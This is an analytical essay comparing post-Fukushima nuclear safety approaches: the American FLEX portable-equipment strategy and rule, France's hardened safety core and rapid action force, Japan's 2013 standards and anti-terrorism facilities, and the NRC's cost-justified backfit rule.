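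The weakest step in the argument is the claim that power and the heat sink are the functions that matter. The evidence for it is good, since risk studies of individual plants had long counted the loss of each as a contributor to risk, and the Fukushima accident was consistent with them. But fuel can be damaged in other ways. NEI assumes that the reactor's cooling circuit stays intact, apart from ordinary leaks and leaks that develop in pump seals. If a large pipe breaks, the reactor loses water much faster than a portable pump connected hours later could replace it. Plants have emergency cooling systems for that accident, but those generally need AC power, so an earthquake that broke a main pipe and also blacked out the site would probably defeat FLEX.

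### From the task force to the present rule

Soon after the accident, the NRC set up a task force of senior staff, which reported on 12 July 2011. It found no imminent risk in letting American plants keep running, and made 12 recommendations. It mainly criticised the patchwork of rules for blackouts, failed shutdowns and large fires that the agency had assembled over thirty years. It thought defence in depth would be stronger if the regulations explicitly covered events outside the design basis.

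It proposed that each plant be able to last at least eight hours without AC power, have the equipment and training to last 72 hours, and arrange in advance for outside supplies after that. As an interim step, plants would protect the pumps they had bought after 2001 to deal with large fires, and buy enough more to serve several reactors at once.

The industry wanted looser requirements. The Commission, which heads the NRC, approved its staff's priorities on 15 December 2011, and NEI set out the FLEX proposal in a letter the next day. According to the NRC's *Compliance with Order EA-12-049* (2017), comments from outside the agency led the staff to a different approach from the one the task force had envisaged. The agency would state what a plant had to achieve, and each company would work out how. The NRC dropped the fixed times and required plants to be able to cope indefinitely.

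The NRC issued Order EA-12-049 on 12 March 2012, a year after the tsunami. It required operators of every American nuclear power plant to be able to maintain or restore core cooling, containment and spent-fuel pool cooling. They had to be able to do this at all of a site's reactors at once and in every operating state, including refuelling. They also had to protect the equipment they would need and train people to use it.

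NEI then wrote the manual for complying with the order. It sent the NRC several drafts between May and August 2012, incorporating many of the staff's exceptions, and the staff endorsed the result, with clarifications, on 29 August. This let the industry write the assumptions against which its regulator would judge it, which is a reasonable cause for unease, but it also gave the NRC a method that plants could start using at once. Operators submitted their plans by the end of February 2013 and had to finish the work within two refuelling cycles or by the end of 2016, whichever came first.

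A permanent regulation took much longer. The NRC adopted it in 2019, after a divided vote, as section 50.155 of its rules, and withdrew the order on 9 September 2022. The text in force in July 2026, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Mitigation of beyond-design-basis events*, has these main requirements:

- Paragraph (b)(1) is the FLEX requirement. Operators must have strategies for natural events outside the design basis, and must develop them on the assumption that all AC power and normal access to the heat sink are gone together. The strategies must work across the whole site and cover core cooling, containment and pool cooling. Operators must also arrange outside help that can support those functions indefinitely, or until the plant no longer needs it.
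- Paragraph (b)(2) is the rule from after the 2001 attacks, for explosions or fires that destroy large areas of the plant. It covers firefighting, limiting damage to the fuel and reducing any release.
- Paragraph (c) concerns the equipment for (b)(1). It must have enough capacity for the job and reasonable protection from natural events as large as those in the design basis.
- Paragraph (d) obliges operators to train the people who would carry out either set of plans.
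- Paragraph (e) obliges them to provide a reliable way of reading the water level in each spent-fuel pool from a distance, until five years after any fuel in the pool last produced power.

The last requirement comes from a second order, issued in March 2012. A working water-level gauge would have spared responders at Fukushima some needless worry about the spent fuel pools.

FLEX's three phases were in the order but are not in the rule. They remain in NEI's manual, which the NRC endorsed for the new rule in *Flexible Mitigation Strategies for Beyond-Design-Basis Events* (2016). A company may propose another method. It may also change how it complies without asking the NRC, provided it first shows that it still meets the rule and keeps a record of the change.

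### What the plan assumes is still working

A plan that assumed nothing would survive would be useless, so NEI had to decide what to assume would survive. Its assumptions are easiest to judge by comparing them with what survived the tsunami at units 1 to 4 of Fukushima Daiichi.

| Item | NEI's starting assumption | Fukushima Daiichi, units 1 to 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grid power | Lost for an extended period | Lost for nine days or more |
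| Emergency generators | All lost | All lost |
| Heat sink | Pumps lost; the water and sturdy pipes remain | Pumps lost |
| Batteries | Working | Lost at units 1, 2 and 4 |
| Switchboards and cables | Working, if protected to the plant's design standard | Mostly flooded |
| Control rods | Fully inserted | Fully inserted |

Applied to Fukushima, NEI's assumptions would have been right about the loss of the generators, the grid and the sea as a heat sink, but wrong about most of the batteries and switchboards. Apart from AC power and the heat sink, NEI counts equipment as available if it can withstand the events in the design basis or sits in a building that can. So although the plan leaves the cause of an accident open, it still makes some assumptions about the damage. It goes beyond the design basis in assuming that every generator has failed, but relies on the design basis to determine what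 equipment the operators have left.

The assumptions about people are stricter. NEI assumes that only the minimum shift is on site when the event begins, as might happen at night, although everyone present is available to help. It also assumes that nothing else goes wrong independently, and it specifically allows planners to leave out an attack on the plant.

### Making the installed equipment last

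Palo Verde Nuclear Generating Station, in the Arizona desert west of Phoenix, has three pressurised water reactors. Its *FLEX Integrated Plan* (2013) lists earthquakes and extreme heat as the hazards that apply there, out of the five classes NEI asks plants to consider. Those hazards affect where the plant keeps its equipment, but once it loses power, its operators have to do much the same jobs in much the same order as operators at a similar reactor on the coast.

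After the reactor shuts down, its water carries the fuel's decay heat to the steam generators. Water boils there, and the steam escapes to the air through valves. Some of the steam also drives a turbine that pumps more water into the steam generators from a tank. This pump needs no AC power, so cooling can continue without it for as long as the pump works, the tank has water and the batteries can power the instruments and controls.

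NEI puts most weight on the first 30 to 60 minutes, when decay heat is greatest. Operators must start the steam-driven pump, by hand at the pump itself if necessary. They may bypass the automatic trips that protect the pump by stopping it, since damage to the pump matters less than damage to the core.

Meanwhile the crew will be trying to restart the generators, and someone has to make the difficult judgment that AC power is not coming back soon and declare an extended blackout. Only then do operators switch off everything they can spare to save the batteries, which is called load shedding. Suppose a battery can carry its full load for four hours and half of that load is dispensable. If the crew sheds that half at once, the battery lasts eight hours. If they wait two hours, half the charge is gone and the battery lasts six hours in all. NEI therefore wants the procedures to force a timely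 decision.

Operators can strip the load down to one set of essential instruments. At a pressurised water reactor these are typically:

- water level and pressure in the steam generators
- pressure and temperature of the reactor coolant
- pressure in the containment
- water level in the spent-fuel pool

The set of gauges is small because each extra one drains the battery. It still has to show whether the cooling is working and warn of damage to the core, because operators switch to separate guidelines for severe accidents once the core is damaged. The crew at Fukushima's unit 1 had neither kind of information when their control room lost power.

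Much of the manual is about small obstacles. Operators need torches and radios. They may also need keys for security doors that don't open without power, and bolt cutters for locked valves. Rooms heat up when ventilation stops, though opening the back doors of an electrical cabinet can be enough to keep it cool. A hot pump room at a boiling water reactor can trigger an automatic valve that cuts off steam to the pump, so operators may have to override it. In cold weather, small pipes may freeze once their electric heating fails. The European stress tests found similar problems, which suggests that walking through a blackout step by step is a good way to find them.

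Each company starts with a gap analysis. Mike Powell of Arizona Public Service, which co-owns Palo Verde, and two colleagues from the reactor maker Westinghouse described the method in Nuclear Engineering International. Engineers work out how long the plant can keep its safety functions using only installed and protected equipment, find whatever runs out first, and look for a way to extend it. They might start load shedding earlier, or fit pump seals that leak less so that the crew doesn't have to cool the reactor down at once. Many plants turned out to have no water tank sure to survive an earthquake or debris thrown by a tornado, so the pump could run out of water near the start of the event.

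### Connecting the portable equipment

The crew has to finish setting up the next stage before the first one runs out. At Palo Verde and most other plants, the urgent job is connecting a portable generator, which restores power to the battery chargers or directly to key circuits, so that the instruments stay on and operators can still work the valves.

A portable pump can then take over from the steam-driven one. Portable pumps work at low pressure, so operators must first let steam out of the steam generators to lower the pressure. They must do this carefully, because they can easily lose the steam that drives the first pump before the second is ready. NEI wants plants to prepare for both a planned changeover and a forced one, in case the installed pump fails early. In some cases the portable equipment may have to stand permanently where the crew will use it, because there would be no time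 to move it.

A pressurised water reactor needs another, smaller supply of water for the reactor itself, because the coolant shrinks as it cools and some escapes through the seals of the main pumps. Cooling also makes it easier for the chain reaction to restart, so this water has to contain boron, which absorbs neutrons. The water can come from a portable pump or from pressurised tanks that empty into the reactor without a pump. The spent-fuel pool is simpler to supply, and the main method may be a hose over the edge.

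NEI requires permanent connection points for all this, with a main and an alternative way of supplying each function. The main connection has to fit both the plant's own equipment and equipment from off site. The alternative can require more work, such as taking the top off a valve, if the plant can show that it would have the time and the people to do it. Palo Verde's operators would therefore not have to improvise with fire engines and unsuitable pipework, as TEPCO's staff did.

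The rule for spares is "N+1", where N is the number of reactors on the site. Palo Verde has three reactors, so it would normally keep four sets of pumps, generators, hoses and cables. A site may instead use one pump big enough for all its reactors, with a second of the same size as a spare. If it has two different ways of performing a function, it doesn't need a spare for either. The extra set covers a pump that won't start or is away for repair. It doesn't help if one event wrecks the building where all four sets are kept, so the value of the spares depends on how the plant stores them.

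A few types of containment rely on igniters, small electric heaters that burn off hydrogen before enough builds up to explode. Igniters only help if they have power before the fuel is badly damaged, so a small crew with one generator may have to choose between using it to prevent that damage and using it to protect the containment in case prevention fails. NEI advises crews to concentrate on cooling the fuel if the installed equipment is running well. If the equipment looks unreliable, they might put the igniters first.

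### Supplies from outside

A site has a limited amount of fuel, clean water and spare parts, and after a disaster on the scale of 2011 grid power may not return for weeks. The NRC gives this as the reason for a third phase, in which equipment from elsewhere supports the plant until normal systems work again.

The industry set up two national response centres, one in Memphis, Tennessee, and one in Phoenix. Each holds several sets of the same pumps, generators, hoses and cables, and the industry plans to get a set to any American plant within 24 hours of a request, by air if the roads are blocked. An earthquake could damage both the Phoenix centre and the Palo Verde plant, which is about an hour's drive away, and this is a good reason to have another centre in Memphis.

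Twenty-four hours is optimistic by European standards, since operators in the stress tests had to assume that no heavy equipment could arrive for 72 hours. A late delivery need not be a disaster, because the site's own portable equipment should still be running. Each operator has to work out how long a delay its plant's stocks of diesel and water would cover.

Clean water is the supply most likely to run short. Operators use the tanks with the purest water first, then move to worse sources in a set order, ending with untreated water. When that water boils, it leaves behind minerals and dirt that can foul the steam generators, so a plant that intends to cope indefinitely may eventually need to bring in a filtering system.

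### How much water the fuel needs

FLEX can do without a cause because of some simple arithmetic. Physicists have a standard approximation, the Way–Wigner formula, for the heat that fuel gives off after shutdown:

P/P₀ = 0.0622 [t^−0.2 − (t + T)^−0.2]

P is the decay heat, P₀ is the reactor's thermal power before shutdown, t is the time since shutdown, and T is how long the reactor had been running, with both times in seconds. The formula has no term for an earthquake, a flood or anything else outside the reactor.

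For a reactor with a thermal power of 3,000 MW that has run for a year, T is about 31.6 million seconds. One hour after shutdown, t is 3,600 seconds. The first term in the brackets is 0.194 and the second is 0.032, which leaves 0.163. Multiplying by 0.0622 gives 1.01% of full power, or about 30 MW. After a day, the same steps give 0.44%, or 13 MW.

Boiling one kilogram of water at atmospheric pressure absorbs about 2.26 MJ, so dividing a reactor's decay heat in megawatts by 2.26 gives the water it needs in kilograms per second. For comparison, an American fire engine must be able to pump at least 750 US gallons a minute, or about 47 kg a second.

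| Time since shutdown | Decay heat | Water boiled away each second | Share of one fire engine's flow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 hour | 30 MW | 13 kg | 28% |
| 8 hours | 18 MW | 8 kg | 17% |
| 1 day | 13 MW | 6 kg | 12% |
| 3 days | 9.5 MW | 4 kg | 9% |
| 1 week | 7 MW | 3 kg | 7% |
| 30 days | 4 MW | 2 kg | 4% |

The numbers are not very sensitive to the assumptions. The example assumes a year at full power, while NEI tells planners to assume at least 100 days. With 100 days, the heat after one hour is 29 MW. The formula is approximate, and a common rule of thumb puts decay heat at 1.5% of full power after an hour. That would mean 45 MW and 20 kg of water a second, still less than half of what the fire engine can pump. The table slightly overstates the water needed, because cold water also absorbs heat as it warms to boiling.

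Palo Verde's reactors are larger, at about 3,990 MW each, so all the figures rise by a third. Together the three would need about 54 kg a second after one hour, which is a little too much for one fire engine. After a day they would need about 24 kg a second, so a single pump could supply the whole site. NEI's option of using one large pump for several reactors is sensible on these numbers.

The total amount of water needed is more of a problem than the flow rate. The 3,000 MW reactor boils away about 700 tonnes over the first day, which is why so much of the planning is about tanks.

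Pressure is the other difficulty, because a fire engine delivers its rated flow at about ten times atmospheric pressure, while a pressurised water reactor runs at about 155 times and its steam generators at about 60 to 70. High pressure held up the fire engines at Fukushima, since lowering it takes power. The portable pump therefore depends on the batteries or on some way of opening valves by hand, which is the strongest reason to worry about NEI's assumption that the batteries survive.

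### The conditions FLEX relies on

FLEX works without a named cause because five things are true of reactors and natural disasters. The case for it weakens wherever one of them doesn't hold.

Engineers know which functions they have to protect. Fuel in a shut-down reactor is safe if water covers it and carries its heat away, and the containment is there in case this fails. Decades of accidents and risk studies have not added any functions to these. FLEX also depends on the chain reaction stopping, but NEI assumes that the control rods will go in and stop it. Portable pumps and generators could not have prevented the accident at Chernobyl, where that function failed.

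Planners can also predict how much cooling a reactor will need. Decay heat can be calculated from the reactor's power and operating history, so a company can buy the right pump years in advance without knowing what will happen. The heat only falls unless the chain reaction restarts, which the boron is there to prevent. If the heat could double on the third day, no one could say how many pumps were enough.

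The assumption that people have hours in which to act holds less well than the others. In the stress tests, some boiling water reactors had well under an hour, which is too little for anybody to haul a pump across a wrecked site. FLEX therefore depends heavily on the installed equipment to provide the time, and at Fukushima's unit 1 that equipment provided none. There is also little time during refuelling, when the reactor is open. In 2012 NEI did not design the strategies explicitly for refuelling, reasoning that reactors spend under 10% of their time in that state, though it did size the connections for it. The 2016 edition has a separate section on shutdown.

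Natural hazards don't adapt to the plan. An aftershock may strike while workers are laying hoses, but its timing doesn't depend on what they are doing. A human attacker could study the plan, find the connection points and destroy them first. NEI excludes a security threat during the event, and this is more than a convenience, because the case for keeping standard equipment in known places is much weaker against somebody who wants it to fail. The separate requirement for explosions and fires covers the damage an attack leaves behind, but it too works best once the attack is over.

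Finally, everybody agrees that a plant is safe when the chain reaction has stopped, water covers the fuel and the containment is intact. Operators can check these conditions with a handful of gauges. NEI leaves plant repairs out of FLEX because nobody can know in advance what would need repairing. That is workable because keeping the plant in a safe state gets easier with time. A month after shutdown, the 3,000 MW reactor needs less than 2 kg of water a second.

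## The case for hardened equipment built into the plant: France and Japan

Under FLEX, a night shift may have to move a generator across a site that an earthquake or flood has just wrecked, and connect it before the batteries run out. French and Japanese regulators did not want the first hours of an accident to depend on this work, so they told operators to build a small set of equipment into each plant, protected against events that would destroy the ordinary systems. The shift would mostly have to switch it on.

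### The French argument

In France the idea came from IRSN, then the state's technical institute for nuclear safety (it merged with the regulator, ASN, in 2025 to form ASNR). IRSN's *Renforcer la sûreté des installations nucléaires françaises* (2013) starts from the fact that an extreme natural event had devastated the whole site at Fukushima. IRSN did not think a tsunami as high as Japan's could strike the French coast, but some other event could still exceed what a French plant was built for. The stress tests had also revealed unlikely but possible combinations of failures.

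IRSN proposed choosing a limited number of items that could maintain the vital safety functions and prevent a massive release, and making them much stronger than the rest of the plant. It called them the *noyau dur*, or hardened safety core. The argument depends on the list being short, because engineers can strengthen and test a few pumps and cables far beyond what would be practical for a whole reactor. IRSN's *Repères* (2021) named water, power and people as three things that had run short at Fukushima. Portable equipment can make up for a shortage of water and power, but it needs more people.

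ASN required a hardened core at every plant in June 2012 and set out the details in January 2014. EDF, which runs all of France's power reactors, had to show that the hardened core could prevent fuel from melting or limit the damage, limit large radioactive releases, and let staff keep managing the emergency.

### What the equipment has to withstand

In its resolution for the Flamanville plant in Normandy, ASN (2014) listed the natural hazards for the hardened core as earthquakes, flooding, extreme winds, lightning, hail and tornadoes. These hazards had to be more severe than those covered by the plant's existing safety case.

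The rule for earthquakes is the most precise. Engineers describe shaking by a response spectrum, which gives the strength of the shaking felt by structures that vibrate at different rates. For the hardened core, the spectrum must:

- be at least 50% above the site's safe shutdown earthquake, which is the earthquake the plant already had to survive
- be at least as severe as the shaking expected at the site once in 20,000 years on average
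- take account of local conditions, especially the soil.

At a plant designed for 0.2 *g*, the 50% rule requires at least 0.3 *g*. EDF has to design new equipment for an even higher spectrum. For existing equipment that it includes in the core, it can use more realistic calculations, but if these don't show that the equipment is strong enough, EDF has to consider reinforcing or replacing it.

The 20,000-year condition adds less protection than it seems to. IRSN gives the usual international design level as a return period of about 10,000 years. Over a fifty-year operating life, moving to 20,000 years lowers the chance of an earthquake stronger than the design level at one site from 0.5% to 0.25%, assuming the estimates are right. The 50% margin is more useful when the estimates are wrong, because applying it doesn't require knowing how often such an earthquake happens.

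EDF had promised further justification for its flood levels, and ASN also ordered it to reassess them by the end of 2014 (ASN, 2016).

### What the hardened core contains

The table shows the main parts and how far EDF had installed them by early 2026. It draws on ASNR's *Actions engagées après l'accident de la centrale nucléaire de Fukushima* (2026) and EDF's *Rapport annuel sur la mise en œuvre des prescriptions du 4e réexamen* (2026). France has 32 reactors of 900 MW, the oldest type still running, and 20 of 1,300 MW.

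| Part | Purpose | Progress |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An extra diesel generator for each reactor, in a protected building | Powers the core's fixed equipment | At every reactor since February 2021 |
| An extra water source, such as a well, basin or tank | Supplies the steam generators and the spent-fuel pool | Last ones under construction, with temporary sources in the meantime |
| A crisis centre at each plant | Shelters the emergency staff and their equipment | Flamanville's opened in October 2020; the others are due in 2026 or 2027 |
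| A cooling system for the containment | Removes heat without venting radioactive gas | At 25 of the 32 reactors of 900 MW |
| A separate emergency supply to the steam generators | Cools the reactor if the normal supplies fail | EDF has done the stage of work that includes it at 6 of the 32 |
| Changes to the reactor building's floor | Spread and cool molten fuel so that it does not melt through the base | EDF fits these at each reactor's fourth ten-yearly inspection |

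The generator and the water source should keep the plant going for 72 hours, and the generator can run unattended for that time.

The core also has its own electrical distribution and control systems, which ASN wanted to be as independent as possible of the existing ones. According to slides published by the French radiation protection society (SFRP, 2015), new equipment must also differ from the existing equipment. A separate network in a protected place directly addresses the flooding of switchgear that happened at Fukushima.

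ASN was also stricter than NEI about stopping the chain reaction. NEI assumed that the control rods would go in, but ASN told EDF to describe how it would make sure they dropped after an extreme earthquake or other listed hazard, and which equipment this required.

The newest French reactor, the EPR at Flamanville, needed few additions because its designers had already allowed for an earthquake stronger than the "extreme" level ASN set after Fukushima. EDF mainly added a basin on top of the cliff, mobile pumps, and supplies of fuel and oil. This suggests that hardening is much easier in a new design than in a plant from the 1980s.

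### The rapid action force

EDF also set up a mobile team, the *Force d'action rapide nucléaire* (FARN), in 2012. According to IRSN, it had 300 trained staff and 52 all-terrain vehicles in 2021, along with air and river transport. It can relieve the crew at a damaged plant or start connecting pumps, generators and compressors within 24 hours. Since the end of 2015 it has been able to help every reactor on a site at once, even the six at Gravelines.

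FARN does more than add a reserve, because the hardened core stops working without it. In a letter to EDF, ASN (2024) listed the jobs on which the safety case relies, with their deadlines:

- within 36 hours, bring a compressor to supply air to the valves that release steam from the steam generators
- within 3 days, refuel the diesel generators, and refill the water tanks or basins at five sites
- within 4 days, add boron to the fuel pools if the reactor was being refuelled
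- within 15 days, connect the mobile parts of a cooling system for the spent-fuel pool.

FARN also has to connect a source of cooling water to the containment system before the pressure gets too high. IRSN singled out this connection as a possible problem in a severe accident.

The hardened core therefore delays the need for people to work on a wrecked site by about a day, but does not remove it. ASN was not satisfied that EDF had checked whether people could do the work. EDF's original answers, in 2012 and 2013, predated the hardened core, and ASN found its plans for newer studies too narrow. It asked EDF to include FARN's own staff, to look beyond the first 24 hours, and to consider boiling fuel pools and toxic chemicals from failed tanks. For the 1,300 MW reactors, ASNR's *Décision no 2025-DC-016* (2025) gives EDF until the end of 2028 to check whether people could do the work for the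 whole hardened core.

### A programme that runs to 2040

France started with the quick and cheap measures. Institut négaWatt (2021), an energy research group, divided the programme into three phases. The first, which EDF mostly finished by 2015 as planned, covered improvements to existing equipment, connection points for mobile equipment, and FARN. The second covered the diesel generators, water sources and crisis centres, and it ran late. ASN had wanted the generators by 2018, but the last one came in 2021.

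EDF is installing the rest of the core during the reviews that French reactors undergo every ten years. It has again divided the work on the 900 MW reactors into stages, and by the end of 2025 had finished the first stage at 25 of them and the second at six. Some equipment needs a further stage, partly because EDF must prove that it will work in very harsh conditions. Of the first two reactors in the programme, Tricastin 1 has until 2028 to complete that stage and Bugey 2 has until 2029. The deadlines for all the work in these reviews run to 2036 for the 900 MW reactors and 2040 for the 1,300 MW reactors. The four 1,450 MW reactors don't start until 2029, according to ASNR.

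EDF met all 105 of its deadlines for the 900 MW reactors in 2025, although ASN had agreed in 2023 to move some of them at EDF's request. Building new equipment into an old plant causes problems that a trailer-mounted pump doesn't. Some wells gave less water than expected. At some reactors, EDF is strengthening the soil under the building that holds the emergency water tank, and contractors must pause between injections to let the ground settle. In 2024, inspectors found defects in cable supports at two reactors at Le Blayais. The supports were strong enough for the older earthquake standard, but EDF had to repair them to meet the hardened-core standard.

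The cost is hard to separate from that of life extension, because EDF does both in the same outages. The European Commission's upper estimate of €200 million per reactor gives about €11 billion for the 56 reactors older than the EPR. This rough figure covers all the improvements after Fukushima and predates the final requirements for the hardened core.

### Japan's 2013 standards

Japan replaced its regulator with the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) in 2012. In July 2013 the NRA issued new standards that every operator had to meet before restarting a reactor. Operators had to reassess the worst earthquake and tsunami that each site could face, and to design for a tsunami larger than any on record there.

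The effect on design values varied a lot between plants. Kyushu Electric raised the design earthquake for its Sendai plant, in the far south-west of Japan, from 0.55 to 0.63 *g*. Tohoku Electric now designs Onagawa, on the same coast as Fukushima Daiichi, for a tsunami of 23.1 m, and has built a seawall that rises 29 m above the sea. The NRA asked for a better design basis for the whole plant, whereas ASN applied its larger earthquake margin only to the hardened core.

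The standards also require equipment for accidents outside the design basis, including mobile pumps and generators. The closest Japanese counterpart to the hardened core is the specialised safety facility, which operators must house in buildings separate from the reactor. It contains an emergency control room, standby power supplies and cooling pumps (The Japan Times, 2020). Staff can use it to cool the reactor remotely even if an aircraft has destroyed the main control room.

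Newspapers usually call these anti-terrorism facilities, but they have other uses. If the second building survived, a control room there with its own power could help after any event that disabled the first one, as the tsunami did at three of Fukushima's units. The Japanese facilities also address deliberate attack, which NEI leaves out of FLEX.

### Deadlines and shutdowns

The NRA first set a deadline of July 2018 for the facilities. Its safety checks took longer than expected, so in 2015 it changed the deadline to five years after it approved a reactor's construction plans. The Jakarta Post (2019) reported that operators were still late, partly because they had to clear a hill or dig a tunnel to make room.

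In April 2019, Kansai Electric, Kyushu Electric and Shikoku Electric told the NRA that they would miss the deadline at 10 reactors, according to CGTN's *Japan nuclear regulator to halt reactors without anti-terrorism systems* (2019). The operators expected delays of one to two and a half years and asked for more time, but the NRA refused. Its chairman, Toyoshi Fuketa, said that no natural disaster had prevented them from doing the work (UPI, 2019). Kansai Electric's shares fell 7.8% and Kyushu Electric's fell 5.8% (Stapczynski, 2019).

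The NRA enforced the rule. Kyushu Electric halted Sendai 1 in March 2020 and Sendai 2 in May. These were the first shutdowns under the rule, and the company had planned for each to last more than eight months. Kansai Electric's deadlines for Takahama 3 and 4 came in August and October that year, and it too had to halt reactors.

The threat of shutdown did get operators to build the facilities. By 2026, they had completed them at 12 reactors, but only one, Oi 4, had met its deadline.

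In August 2026 the NRA relaxed the rule, saying that the five years would run from the start of a reactor's operation (Malay Mail, 2026). Without the change, Onagawa 2 would have had to stop in December. TEPCO's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 was the fifteenth reactor to restart under the 2013 standards, in early 2026. Its deadline moves from September 2029 to April 2031, according to Adnkronos' *Japan Eases Rule on N-Plant Antiterror Facility Deadline*. The change does not help reactors that have already missed their deadlines, so Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 7 and Tokai 2 can't run until their facilities are finished.

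The NRA's chairman defended the change as a realistic way to get the facilities built without lowering safety standards. The change makes some sense, because an idle reactor poses much less danger than a running one, and the old rule counted idle years toward the deadline. But the operator could have been building during those years. Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 can now run for five years without its facility, instead of about three and a half.

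Onagawa 2 and Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 are both boiling water reactors. Without countermeasures, some reactors of that type may last well under an hour in a blackout, so equipment already in place should be especially important at these two units.

### Installed against portable equipment

The best argument for installed equipment is speed. Nobody can move a portable pump into position in half an hour on a wrecked site. Until portable equipment is in place, FLEX depends on the plant's ordinary pumps, batteries and electrical panels still working, whereas a French reactor has a separate generator and switchboards for this period.

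Installed equipment is also more certain to work, at least on paper. French engineers have to show that each item in the hardened core can survive an earthquake at least 50% stronger than the one the plant was designed to withstand. The American rule requires only reasonable protection of FLEX equipment from events as large as those in the design basis, so a larger event could damage the equipment as well as the plant.

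Portable equipment is better when the damage is unexpected. A crew can take a pump to whichever connection point still works, send for another if it breaks, or lend it to the reactor next door. A fixed pump is useless if its room floods or burns. Equipment brought in from another region also can't have been damaged by the same earthquake, which is a good reason for France to have FARN as well as the hardened core.

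American plants also got their protection much sooner, with a final deadline at the end of 2016. Some French reactors will not have the full hardened core until the late 2030s, more than 25 years after Fukushima. If an accident happened while operators were waiting for the better system, the portable equipment they bought in the first few years would matter more.

For a new reactor, the choice is fairly easy, because engineers can design the hardened equipment in from the start. For an old one, it seems better to buy portable equipment at once and then install fixed equipment for the jobs that must start before people can act. France did roughly this, and installed the generators before most of the other fixed equipment. The two countries disagree mainly about whether fixed equipment is worth the money once a plant has the portable equipment. The hardened core is most valuable at plants that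 can last only a very short time in a blackout, and least valuable at those that can last a day without help.

### A longer list of hazards

Critics can fairly object that a hardened core still depends on a list of hazards. Someone has to choose how strong an earthquake it must survive, and IRSN made defining new, higher hazard levels the first task in building a hardened core. ASN then listed the hazards. An event worse than the new levels, or one of a type nobody listed, can destroy the core along with everything else.

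Adding a percentage to an estimate doesn't help much if the estimate is less than half the true value, as TEPCO's was. France does not use its 50% rule for floods, but if TEPCO had applied it to the 6.1 m tsunami it calculated in 2009, it would have protected a hardened core against 9.2 m of water. The ground at units 1 to 4 was about 10 m above the sea, so a new generator and switchboard in the basement would have met the standard, but the 14 m wave would still have flooded them.

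In 2025 ASNR told EDF to study whether it could reinforce the hardened cores at Belleville and Saint-Alban against even stronger earthquakes, because it was unsure about its extreme earthquake level and about local conditions. EDF has not finished building to the existing level at either plant.

The French have a good reply, that ASN's list of natural hazards determines only how strong the equipment is. ASN also requires the hardened core to work after the loss of all other power and every other heat sink, and does not specify a cause. If a fault in the control software or a fire in a switch room cut off the normal supplies, the extra diesel generator could still restore power, although neither event is on the list. The equipment is useful against unlisted hazards as long as it survives them.

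EDF's operating procedures did not take full advantage of this. Under the plans that ASN reviewed in 2024, crews would switch to the hardened-core procedures if an earthquake alarm coincided with a loss of the heat sink or of power. Otherwise, they would switch only if, after an earthquake alarm or while already responding to a flood or high winds, they agreed that the ordinary control system was malfunctioning. If power was lost without an earthquake alarm, flood or high winds, they would stay in the normal accident procedures, which respond to the state of the reactor whatever the cause. ASN thought the crew's agreement was too open to interpretation, and told EDF to keep checking whether the crew needed to switch, whichever accident procedure they were following.

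In 2014 ASN had also asked EDF to work out what would happen beyond the new limits and to identify, by June 2015, which more extreme situations the hardened core could still handle.

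## The case for regulating only credible and cost-justified risks

ASN's request that EDF look beyond the new limits has no clear stopping point, because an engineer can always imagine a larger earthquake or flood. American law limits such demands by requiring the regulator to justify the cost of most new requirements on existing plants. In July 2026 the NRC also proposed sorting possible accidents at new reactors by how often they are likely to start and leaving out the rarest.

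### Reasons for a limit

Money and skilled engineers are scarce. A year of engineering work on a once-in-a-million-years tsunami takes time away from diesel generators, which fail far more often. Every added pump also needs testing, maintenance and trained staff, and brings new ways for things to go wrong. If the cost closes a nuclear plant and a coal plant replaces it, the public may well be less safe.

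If the duty is to prepare for anything, nobody can tell when they have done enough, either. NEI justified FLEX by arguing that nobody can put an upper limit on natural hazards. Taken alone, that argument would justify a 15 m seawall, then a 20 m one, then a third spare pump. FLEX has a limit only because its designers chose one. If regulators have to choose a limit anyway, it seems better to state it in advance and apply it to everyone.

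The best historical evidence for this view is Three Mile Island. Before 1979, American regulators and companies put much of their effort into preparing for a sudden break of the largest coolant pipe, and assumed that a plant that could survive such a break could also survive smaller leaks. The accident began with a minor fault and a relief valve that stuck open. The operators misread the resulting leak and cut back the emergency cooling water. John Kemeny's presidential commission on the accident criticised this preoccupation with large breaks. A federal risk study had already found in 1975 that small leaks contributed more than large breaks to the risk of a meltdown.

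The same reasoning can also exclude too much, as it did when TEPCO discounted a large earthquake off Fukushima and many European operators did not assess the higher floods in the stress tests. A limit on which risks to regulate therefore depends on a sound method for deciding what falls outside it.

### The backfit rule

A backfit is a new safety requirement imposed on a plant that is already licensed. Section 50.109 of the NRC's regulations covers changes to a plant's equipment, design, procedures or organisation that result from a new rule or a new staff interpretation of an old one. The NRC may normally require such a change only if its analysis shows that it would substantially increase public protection and that the increase justifies the direct and indirect costs. The analysis must consider the cost of shutting the plant down for the work, the radiation dose to workers, and whether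 the change would make the plant more complicated to run.

The NRC does not have to pass this test if it is making a plant comply with an existing requirement, if the change is necessary for adequate protection of the public, or if it is redefining what adequate protection means. Adequate protection is the minimum that the Atomic Energy Act requires, and the NRC must enforce it whatever it costs. A 1985 version of the rule was unclear about this. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, sued, and a federal appeals court struck the rule down in 1987. The NRC issued a corrected version the following year.

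The Commission has never defined adequate protection numerically. It decides case by case, so much depends on whether it considers a measure necessary for that protection or merely beneficial.

In outline, a measure that is merely beneficial passes if it costs no more than the harm it is expected to prevent. In 2016 Japan's government estimated that Fukushima would cost ¥21.5 trillion, or about $190 billion at the time. A measure that lowers the yearly chance of a $200 billion accident by 1 in 100,000 is worth $2 million a year, or $40 million over twenty years. American agencies usually discount future benefits, which reduces the total to about $30 million at 3% a year and $21 million at 7%.

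The estimated benefit of a safety measure is proportional to the estimated frequency of the accident it would prevent. If engineers underestimate that frequency tenfold, they will reject worthwhile measures that cost more than a tenth of their true benefit. Under the NRC's guidelines, staff also usually drop a proposal early if it would cut the chance of core damage by less than about 1 in 100,000 a year.

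### How the NRC justified its 2012 orders

On 12 March 2012 the NRC issued three orders. It said that two of them, the FLEX order and an order requiring reliable containment vents at certain boiling water reactors, were necessary for adequate protection, so it did not have to show that their benefits exceeded their costs. It instead called the third order, on spent-fuel pool gauges, a significant safety improvement and exempted it from the backfit rule.

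The NRC's own task force had found no imminent risk in letting the plants run, and it is hard to see how plants that were safe enough to run could lack something necessary for adequate protection. The NRC answered that Fukushima had provided new information about what an extreme natural event could do to a plant. That is reasonable, since a standard of adequacy should change as regulators learn more. But it meant that the agency's most expensive requirement after Fukushima did not have to pass the cost test.

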